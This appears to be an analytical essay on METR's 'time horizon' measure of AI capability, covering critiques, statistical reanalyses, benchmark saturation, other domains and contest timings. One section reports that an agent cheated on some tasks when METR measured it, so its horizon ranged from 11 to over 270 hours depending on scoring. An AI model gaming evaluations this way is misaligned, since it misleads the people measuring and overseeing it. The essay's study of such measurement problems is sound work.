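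Someone paid $75 an hour for a task that takes two hours on average would earn $300 by finishing first in one hour ($75 in wages, $75 for success and $150 for speed). Finishing in three hours without the speed bonus would also earn $300. Working slowly therefore pays the same per task but a third as much per hour, which makes it a bad choice for anyone with other work available. Those who left hard tasks for better-paid ones evidently had other work. The pay scheme may have caused more trouble by encouraging people to quit than by encouraging them to work slowly.

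METR gave Witkin no comment before publication. One of its researchers discussed several of the same choices in METR's January 2026 post on limitations, without naming Witkin. The researcher agreed that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but argued that applying one convention consistently mattered most.

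Others replied to Witkin that the doubling time is still right if all the times are wrong by the same factor. He answered that the factor varies, because he expects specialists to be much faster than METR's baseliners on long tasks but hardly faster on very short ones. Using specialists' times would then compress the scale and lengthen the doubling time. But in METR's internal issues, which he cites as evidence of inflated times, the maintainers' advantage was largest on the five-minute jobs and smaller on the 20-minute one. No one has both a specialist's and a baseliner's time for a long task.

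He is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. He goes too far in claiming that this uncertainty would be impossible to calculate, a claim he bases partly on the same people having done several tasks. Psychometricians routinely handle such data by estimating each person's speed along with how time-consuming each item is. No statistical model can correct for the way METR found its baseliners, though.

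If METR has overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of three relative to the shortest, correcting the error would remove about 1.6 of the nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 240. The same error would have a larger effect on the trend since 2023, because there were only about 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 170. METR's researcher passed on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

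A commenter on Transformer argued that the graph clearly contains some signal and that the useful question is how far to trust it. Witkin replied that readers shouldn't update on it at all, because the noise made the details no better than a coin flip, though he conceded that the graph was decent evidence that AI was improving at software engineering. His position is hard to reconcile with the size of the trend. Even if METR had inflated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of 18 and those for the shortest not at all, the horizon would still have doubled about every 11 months.

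## What happens to the scale when tasks take days or weeks?

METR paid the people it timed for up to eight hours per task, and the time horizons of the best AI systems passed eight hours in early 2026. METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. Longer tasks cost far more to time, and a computer program can rarely score them.

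### What a month-long baseline costs

A one-month task is 167 working hours. At the $143.61 hourly rate that Kwa and colleagues used, one attempt would cost about $24,000 and four successful attempts about $96,000. Timing 31 such tasks this way would cost about $3 million, not counting failed attempts, compared with about $363,000 for all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, so the total could be twice as high. Each attempt would also last at least a month, during which AI systems would keep improving.

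The people willing to spend a month on a test may not resemble those who did the short tasks. ErnestScribbler worried that METR's stronger baseliners may have worked on its harder tasks. If so, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, which could change the doubling time. He asked METR for the data to check this.

For long tasks, METR has so far relied mostly on estimates of human completion time. In its January 2026 suite, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times, up from 8 of 14 in the old suite.

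Marcus's critique of METR's method, *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the long tasks, in which a programmer writes code to match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, without counting any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes. Since METR paid for only eight hours, that figure probably comes from an estimate or a trial run, despite its precision.

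### Running out of tasks that AI systems fail

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, the suite is saturated and provides little evidence about how much longer a task the system could complete.

The table shows the pass rates that METR's formula predicts for three horizons, assuming a slope of 0.86. The longest tasks in the 2025 suite took about 30 hours.

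| 50% horizon | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89% | 59% | 31% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 72% | 45% |
| 48 hours | 97% | 82% | 60% |

Going from a 24-hour horizon to a 48-hour one raises the pass rate on eight-hour tasks by 10 percentage points, or about three tasks out of 31. A different set of 31 tasks could easily have changed the number of passes by two or three. The system with the 48-hour horizon passes more than half of the 30-hour tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task METR has tested, and the 48-hour figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

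Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end of the interval is more than five times the estimate. METR's additional long tasks had just cut this ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 is higher than either figure. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee argues that nobody can tell whether progress really sped up or the jump is a statistical artefact.

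As the suite saturates, the horizons also depend more on how METR analyses the data. Correcting for noise in the task lengths cut Opus 4.6's horizon to under 8 hours, though METR could not rule out effects ranging from no change to a 60% drop. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the best systems' horizons by 10 to 15%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which took failed human attempts into account, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

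Counting the failures would therefore raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. Both corrections are reasonable. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as the usual spread between people, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, giving its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, a length at which METR still has plenty of tasks. But two more doublings would bring that to 16 hours as well, which would take eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

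Some forecasters have tried to estimate horizons from other measures. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best systems can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume, but can't show, that a pattern seen in weaker systems continues past the end of METR's suite.

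### One model, three horizons

Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the agent cheated. Counting them as failures gave the lowest figure, and counting them as passes gave the highest. METR did not consider the figures robust.

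The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A few disputed results can change the estimate a lot. In the table above, the pass rates on eight-hour tasks for a 12-hour horizon and a 48-hour horizon differ by 23 percentage points, or about seven tasks out of 31. A system that cheats on seven long tasks could have either horizon, depending on how those attempts are scored.

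### Work that no program can score

METR can write clear instructions and a scoring program for tasks that take a few hours, but this is harder for most jobs that take weeks. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goals change along the way, or colleagues disagree about whether the finished work is good.

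Kwa and colleagues listed several of these differences themselves, and Witkin quotes their list in his critique. Automatic scoring restricts the format of answers, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. None of the tasks involve cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

This affects which long tasks can get into the suite. Someone had to write 3,000 words of rules before METR could use the payment task, and a programmer whose client had only a vague idea of those rules might spend days finding them out. If METR adds only long tasks that a program can score, the top of its scale will represent an unusual kind of long work, probably one that suits AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 35% of everyday research tasks that would take a person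 four to eight hours, which is lower than a 16-hour horizon would suggest.

### Measuring in dollars instead of hours

METR has also tried using cost as the scale for open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

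METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

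Six AI models then worked from a version that the volunteers had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's time.

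This method needs no pass mark, so it can credit an agent for a small improvement. It also includes the cost of failed ideas, which the contributors said took up most of their time. But the cost of human work is based on two people's recollections and a language model's estimates, so METR has replaced one uncertain human figure with another. If speedups get harder to find as the code improves, averaging over the whole contest would also make human work look cheaper than it would be at the point where the AI models started.

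### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues on capabilities relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, and press reports put the doubling time at about 110 days. That is between METR's two January estimates for recent systems, 89 and 131 days, so the longer tasks don't seem to have changed the pace much.

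The new tasks extend the scale, but its top still depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take. If METR's estimators are as optimistic as software teams usually are, with projects overrunning by 30 to 40%, the true times would be about a third longer. That would raise the horizons by less than half a doubling, or under two months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If people estimate one-day tasks correctly but underestimate one-month tasks by a factor of three, the scale understates the distance between them by more than one and a half doublings.

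Nguyen and Fithian had suggested the month before reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots as benchmarks add longer tasks. The plots help show whether human completion time still tracks difficulty for AI. The November update includes an appendix on such diagnostics and another on estimating difficulty and timing people.

METR also gave the models tasks that call for judgment. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and did not consider useful in any case. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

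Two tasks are too few to show how far AI systems lag behind on judgment in general. It would also help to know how often METR's researchers find a colleague's first proposal useful, since a strict panel might reject most human designs too. But these tasks do test something that automatically scored problems leave out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

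### Is a month of work one task?

METR counts work as one long task only if people can't split it into independent pieces, but people can split most long projects in part. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers made training 33 times as fast, which is about 350 successive speedups of 1%. At 16 hours each, those speedups would take 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Each record built on earlier ones, but volunteers reached that speed in about two years, partly because different people could try different ideas at the same time. If each of the 82 records needed one day of work that had to wait for the previous record, that sequential work would take 82 working days, or about four months.

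The same project could therefore count as a three-year task or a four-month one, about three doublings apart on METR's scale, depending on which figure an evaluator uses. Timing one person from start to finish wouldn't settle which figure to use, because one person has to do the separable parts one after another.

Splitting a project is also work. Suppose a manager divides a month-long job into 20 one-day tasks for an AI system with a one-day horizon. The manager has to decide what the tasks are, check the results and notice when one piece of work breaks another. The system is attempting 20 one-day tasks, but if it also had to do the manager's work, it would be attempting a month-long task.

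The length of a task is harder to define when the work involves other people. In its January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons, METR noted that most months-long tasks require collaboration, while all of its own tasks are self-contained. According to the post, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone on a three-year project if it gets the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. METR concludes that there is no right answer as to which it means, because none of its tasks have the system talk with a person over several turns.

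### A horizon without limit

The same post says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If a system could complete most projects of any length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so there would be no task length to report.

Steady doubling can't produce a system with an infinite time horizon by any particular date, because a horizon that doubles every four months is still finite after a century. The doublings would have to get faster. Suppose the next one takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months.

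Small differences in this rate therefore change forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has a forecasting model with a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Depending on its value, the model's date for the first AI system that can automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050. METR says there is little data to determine that value. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of systems released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but those data could not show a change that began later.

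An infinite horizon would also require more than matching a skilled person, because an AI system would have to keep succeeding at task lengths where most individual people fail. A system that performed exactly as METR's baseliners did would have a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Better incentives might have raised that figure, but even motivated professionals abandon some long projects and get others wrong.

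## How well does human time predict what AI systems find hard?

Human time is a useful difficulty scale only if AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. They do on METR's tasks, but the strength of the relationship depends on the range of task lengths, the field and the kind of work, and it nearly disappears over one part of METR's scale.

### What the 80% figure means

Kwa and colleagues (2025) calculated each task's average success rate across 16 AI models, from GPT-2 to o3, and plotted it against the logarithm of human time. A straight line explained about 80% of the variation between tasks, a correlation of roughly −0.9. On this line, average success is 66% for a one-minute task and falls by 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, to 25% at one hour and 4% at eight hours.

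Response time explained only about a quarter of the variation in difficulty among the medical licensing questions. Much of the difference from METR's results could come from the range of times. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings. If they are spread evenly over that range, a line that explains 80% of the variation misses a typical task by about 17 percentage points. The range from half an hour to eight hours covers only four doublings, and the same line with the same scatter would explain about 19% of the variation within it. Human time therefore distinguishes a one-minute task from an eight-hour one very well, but it is much worse at predicting whether AI systems will struggle more with a particular one-hour task or a particular two-hour one.

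Averaging success rates over 16 models hides differences between them. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. Success rates also jump at the one-minute mark, where the tasks switch from METR's short SWAA questions to HCAST. METR timed the two sets differently, so part of the relationship between human time and AI success may come from the change of test.

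Repeated attempts show that a system's success depends heavily on the individual task. If a system had a 50% chance on a given task, six independent attempts would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if attempts were independent, METR's formula with a shared slope would predict all successes or all failures for about 60% of system-task pairs, but the actual figure is 83%. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on tasks of about two hours are therefore part of a general pattern.

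### Where the line goes flat

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption.

Their first model replaces the straight line with a curve:

ln(odds of success) = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

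Here f converts human time into AI difficulty. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that never falls. Its shape is fitted to the data, and all 26 systems share it. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each system, but these predicted no better than straight lines, probably because there was too little data for each curve.

The second model is a form of item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time:

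difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + the task's own deviation

The family effect captures whatever makes a group of related tasks, such as crosswords, easier or harder than their length suggests. The model also allows for correlation between one system's repeated attempts at the same task, so eight failures on one task count as less evidence than eight independent failures. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve by averaging over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

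The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose going from 3 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as a third of a doubling does elsewhere. With the slope of 0.86 from the earlier worked example, a system with a 3-minute horizon would already pass about 45% of 30-minute tasks, so it would need to gain only five percentage points on them for its horizon to reach 30 minutes. A system with a 30-minute horizon would pass about 12% of 5-hour tasks, so it would need to gain 38 points for its horizon to reach 5 hours.

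Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. People may spend much of a ten-minute task reading instructions and submitting the answer, which would make human time a poor measure of the work itself. Whatever the cause, the flat stretch affects how to read METR's chart for 2023 and 2024. The leading systems' horizons rose from a few minutes (GPT-4) to 39 minutes (o1) in those years, and much of that rise was in the range where extra length added little difficulty.

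### Does the curve predict better?

Nguyen and Fithian tested their more flexible curve on tasks it had not been fitted to, because such a curve will always fit its own data at least as well as a straight line. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. Because each family stayed in one group, a model could not be fitted to one crossword and tested on another.

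Two of the four scores assess the predicted probabilities at every task length, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for the 80% horizon gives a penalty of 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, so the best horizon is the task length at which the chance of success falls below 80%. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families gives 12 tests, and both new models beat the straight line on all of them.

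The improvement comes largely from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves and the straight line nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis changes little for them. Most differences for individual systems were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence for the new statistical models accumulates only when all 26 systems are pooled.

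### Two plots for checking the scale

Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing two plots with any time horizon, one of which shows each task's human time against its estimated AI difficulty, with the fitted curve. To judge how well time predicts difficulty, they measure both in standard deviations across the suite. If difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time, then time accounts for half the variation in difficulty (0.71 squared is 0.5), which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. A steeper curve means a ratio above 1. The ratio is good over METR's suite as a whole but poor for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

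The second plot has a line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the chance of success changes as newer systems come out. Wide gaps between the lines mean that the chance of success depends strongly on length. In the new fit, the 4-minute and 15-minute lines are close together, so a system that can do tasks of one length can usually do tasks of the other, and the difference in length doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

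These plots can only show whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so equally well for tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks resemble real work, that a single number can describe a task's difficulty for every system, and that human times mean the same thing across tasks. Most critics of METR dispute one of those assumptions.

### Horizon or ability?

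The item response model also estimates each system's overall ability, without converting it into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than the model's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks more accurately than it tracks the length of task a system can do.

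*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, suggested that METR's time horizon might add little to a plain accuracy score. It also pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading systems of 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its system's horizon by training it on those topics, even unintentionally.

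If the horizon is mainly a relabelled ability score, it still ranks systems correctly, but its value in minutes becomes doubtful. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, the data hardly support a claim about length such as "this system can do 10-minute tasks".

Jonas Moss went further in a February 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong, concluding that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories of progress and that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An 80% horizon could be that far off because of the flat stretch, where pass rates change little with task length. Suppose a system passes 82% of two-minute tasks and 78% of 30-minute ones. Its 80% horizon is somewhere between two and 30 minutes, and an error of two percentage points in the pass rates could move it to either end of that 15-fold range.

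The flat stretch could also mislead forecasters about the pace of progress. If a system's ability improved at a steady rate, its horizon would shoot up as it crossed the flat stretch and then slow down again. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their models don't use release dates, so the formula doesn't build in the growth in METR's chart.

### Messiness

To find out what makes one task harder than another of the same length, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that often distinguish difficult real work from test problems. These included novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes while the agent is working.

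Among tasks that take humans the same time, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But their success on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. Messiness therefore seems to make a task harder by a roughly fixed amount, much as a longer completion time does. This comparison covers only tasks that a program can score, so the pattern may not hold for messier work.

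Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

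GPT-4 often got stuck in a loop, whereas o1 more often stopped before it had finished. The two columns cover different tasks, because o1 solved many that GPT-4 failed, and its failures came on harder ones. Both kinds of failure are worse when the agent gets no sign from its environment that it has gone wrong. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled most without clear feedback, or when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

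*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, looked for factors besides human time that could explain the newest systems' results. For each task, it took the difference between a system's actual success rate and the rate predicted by that system's fitted curve, averaged over Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A language model graded the tasks on factors such as how close they were to the systems' training data and how easily an agent could check its exact score. The post called the initial results unpromising. These factors may matter less than expected, or the grader may have judged them badly. The differences also include errors in the human times, which no property of the task would explain.

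### Other fields

Software tasks are only a small part of what people do at work. In METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other fields. METR reports that horizons also grew exponentially there, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 1,000-fold difference would equal about ten doublings, or almost six years of progress at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original 2025 paper. A system's one-hour horizon in software is therefore a very poor guide to the length of task it can do in another field.

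For tasks that required understanding a video, Kwa and Cheng found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success, and they questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure there. This may be because watching an hour-long film takes a person an hour whether the question at the end is about the plot or the colour of a coat in the first scene.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak relationship in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which covers a broad range of workplace tasks that a language model can attempt. A model succeeded if its work was at least minimally sufficient without human edits. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded at about 70% of tasks that take people an hour and 50% of tasks that take them a week. If a week is 40 working hours, the slope is about 0.23. A model with the same one-week horizon but the 0.86 slope from the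 software example would have succeeded at 96% of the one-hour tasks.

Because the curve is so shallow, small improvements in success rates produce large changes in the horizon. In the 15 months from the second quarter of 2024, the 50% horizon grew more than tenfold, from between three and four hours to a week. Judging by the later curve, the success rate on a task of three and a half hours rose from 50% to about 64% over the same period. Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.8 months, close to recent estimates for software. The doubling times are similar even though task length predicts success strongly in METR's suite and only weakly in theirs, so a steady trend in horizons is not evidence that human time measures difficulty well.

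### Kinds of work inside one company

In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed tasks that its own researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate was 46%, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it was 35%, up from 13%.

OpenAI did not time people on these tasks. It estimated how long a human would need for each one and used that as a stand-in for difficulty. Under the method it described in September, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November report. It did not explain how it made the time estimates. Errors in them would make the two groups of tasks look more alike, so length might matter somewhat more than these percentages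 suggest.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's report gives three figures, and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more from the same data. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for three broader categories between August and October.

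| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

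The success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks that take people four to eight hours than on tasks that take two to four. It was 54 points lower on writing serving code than on monitoring training runs. If the odds of success kept falling with length at the same rate, a task would have to be about 40 times longer to lower the success rate by 54 points. This comparison overstates the effect of the kind of work if monitoring tasks are mostly short and serving tasks mostly long, and the published figures don't separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work. But a manager deciding what to give an agent would still learn a lot from knowing the kind of work, perhaps more than from an estimate in hours.

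The rise since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) also reports. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. If they respond to better agents by making more ambitious requests, the success rate understates the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, though these are tasks that nobody needed done.

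### Is the scale arbitrary?

Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that human time makes no sense as an axis. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, and counting would take much longer in an unfamiliar script. The time needed to answer a question depends on its length, how much reasoning it needs, and what the person already knows. METR's chart put GPT-4 at four minutes, but Marcus and Davis thought one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on each.

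Songwriting is hard to place on a scale of human completion time. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. An average of those times wouldn't describe either case.

They are probably right about the two sets of tasks. The gap between 30 seconds and 20 minutes is a factor of 40, the same as the gap between monitoring and serving code at OpenAI, and METR expects larger differences between fields. A horizon describes a system's performance on a particular collection of tasks. As METR explains on its measurements page, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours.

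Human time still helps predict AI performance within METR's collection. Average success falls steadily as human time increases, and a smooth curve can predict results on unseen task families. Marcus and Davis's examples mix kinds of tasks that METR keeps apart. METR's suite doesn't include songwriting, for instance, which has no pass mark. Counting words is a fairer test, because a longer passage takes a person more time without being more complicated, and whether AI systems find such repetition hard is a separate question from whether they find difficult reasoning hard.

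Their other complaint, that the chart can't be used to predict which questions a system will answer correctly, is accurate. The high rate of unanimous results supports it, because among tasks of the same length, success depends mainly on the particular task. Second Thoughts defended the scale for the more modest purpose of comparing systems too far apart for any single benchmark to compare, and rejected the popular reading of the chart as a forecast of human-level AI within five years.

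### Naam's comparison with real work

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that human time can order tasks on a benchmark but denies that the resulting horizons apply to real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside those companies. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons projected from METR's data were roughly six hours for the Google comparison, or 41 times longer, and nine hours for the OpenAI comparison, or 33 times longer.

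Some of the gap comes from differences in whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. Nobody knows whether the full factor of ten applies, but if OpenAI's estimates are for one of its own researchers, it would reduce the gaps to about fourfold and threefold. Those are at most two doublings, or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

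The choice of 80% success also matters. OpenAI's two published groups of tasks allow a rough estimate of both horizons with METR's formula, if the groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means of their lower and upper limits).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
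| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In May, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least seven times OpenAI's October figure. METR's caveat about newcomers could explain that gap by itself. The model's 80% horizon of four hours is about 15 times OpenAI's. Real work looks much further behind the benchmark at 80% success than at 50%, because success falls more gradually with length on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. Many short requests fail for reasons that have little to do with how long they would take a person.

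The estimates are also relevant to Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Between March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam found similarly slow growth at 80% between June and October. The 80% estimates are fragile because they extrapolate from a curve through two points, both below 50%. The mix of delegated tasks may also have changed.

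Naam's explanation is that benchmarks leave out the messier parts of real jobs because they are scored automatically, and METR's results on tasks that call for judgment are consistent with this. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also investigated Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, while Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both analyses concern scores on an index of capabilities, so they don't show how fast agents are getting better at completing researchers' actual requests.

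## What do contest solve times and time limits show?

METR usually has about four timed attempts at each task, while a programming contest can have thousands of people attempting the same problem at once under the same rules. The organisers publish the results, but most contest times measure something other than how long a skilled person needs.

### What contests record

Mathematics contests set a time limit and record scores, but not how long contestants spend on each problem. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, or 90 minutes each. These figures are averages of the time allowed, and a contestant may finish the first AIME problem in two minutes and spend an hour on the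 last.

Every IMO problem gets the same 90 minutes, although the third problem of the day is normally much harder than the first. RE-Bench similarly gives every task eight hours. For most IMO contestants, 90 minutes per problem is not enough. Only seven of 666 got full marks in 2026 (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026).

Programming contests record individual times. Codeforces and AtCoder hold frequent online contests, and the ICPC is a contest for university teams of three. Contestants submit a program, and the organisers' software runs it on hidden tests and accepts or rejects it. The recorded time is the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission. In the ICPC, each earlier rejected submission for that problem adds 20 penalty minutes. A team that solves a problem at minute 50 after two rejections therefore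 has 90 minutes on the scoreboard, although it worked on the problem for at most 50. DeepMind tested its AlphaCode system on Codeforces problems, and the tables in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) give submission times, incorrect submissions and penalty times separately.

In security contests known as capture the flag, teams find and exploit a weakness in a program or website to obtain a secret string, the flag. The usual time statistic is the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took.

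| Contest | What the organisers record | Why it differs from human time |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Score after 3 hours on 15 problems | No time for any single problem |
| IMO | Score after 4.5 hours on 3 problems, twice | No time for any single problem |
| ICPC, Codeforces, AtCoder | Minutes from the start to an accepted answer | Includes time spent on other problems |
| Capture the flag | Time until the first team succeeds | Describes only the fastest team |

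### The limit on the program

Programming contests also have a time limit that applies to the program instead of the person. This limit is often a couple of seconds, and a correct program that runs longer fails.

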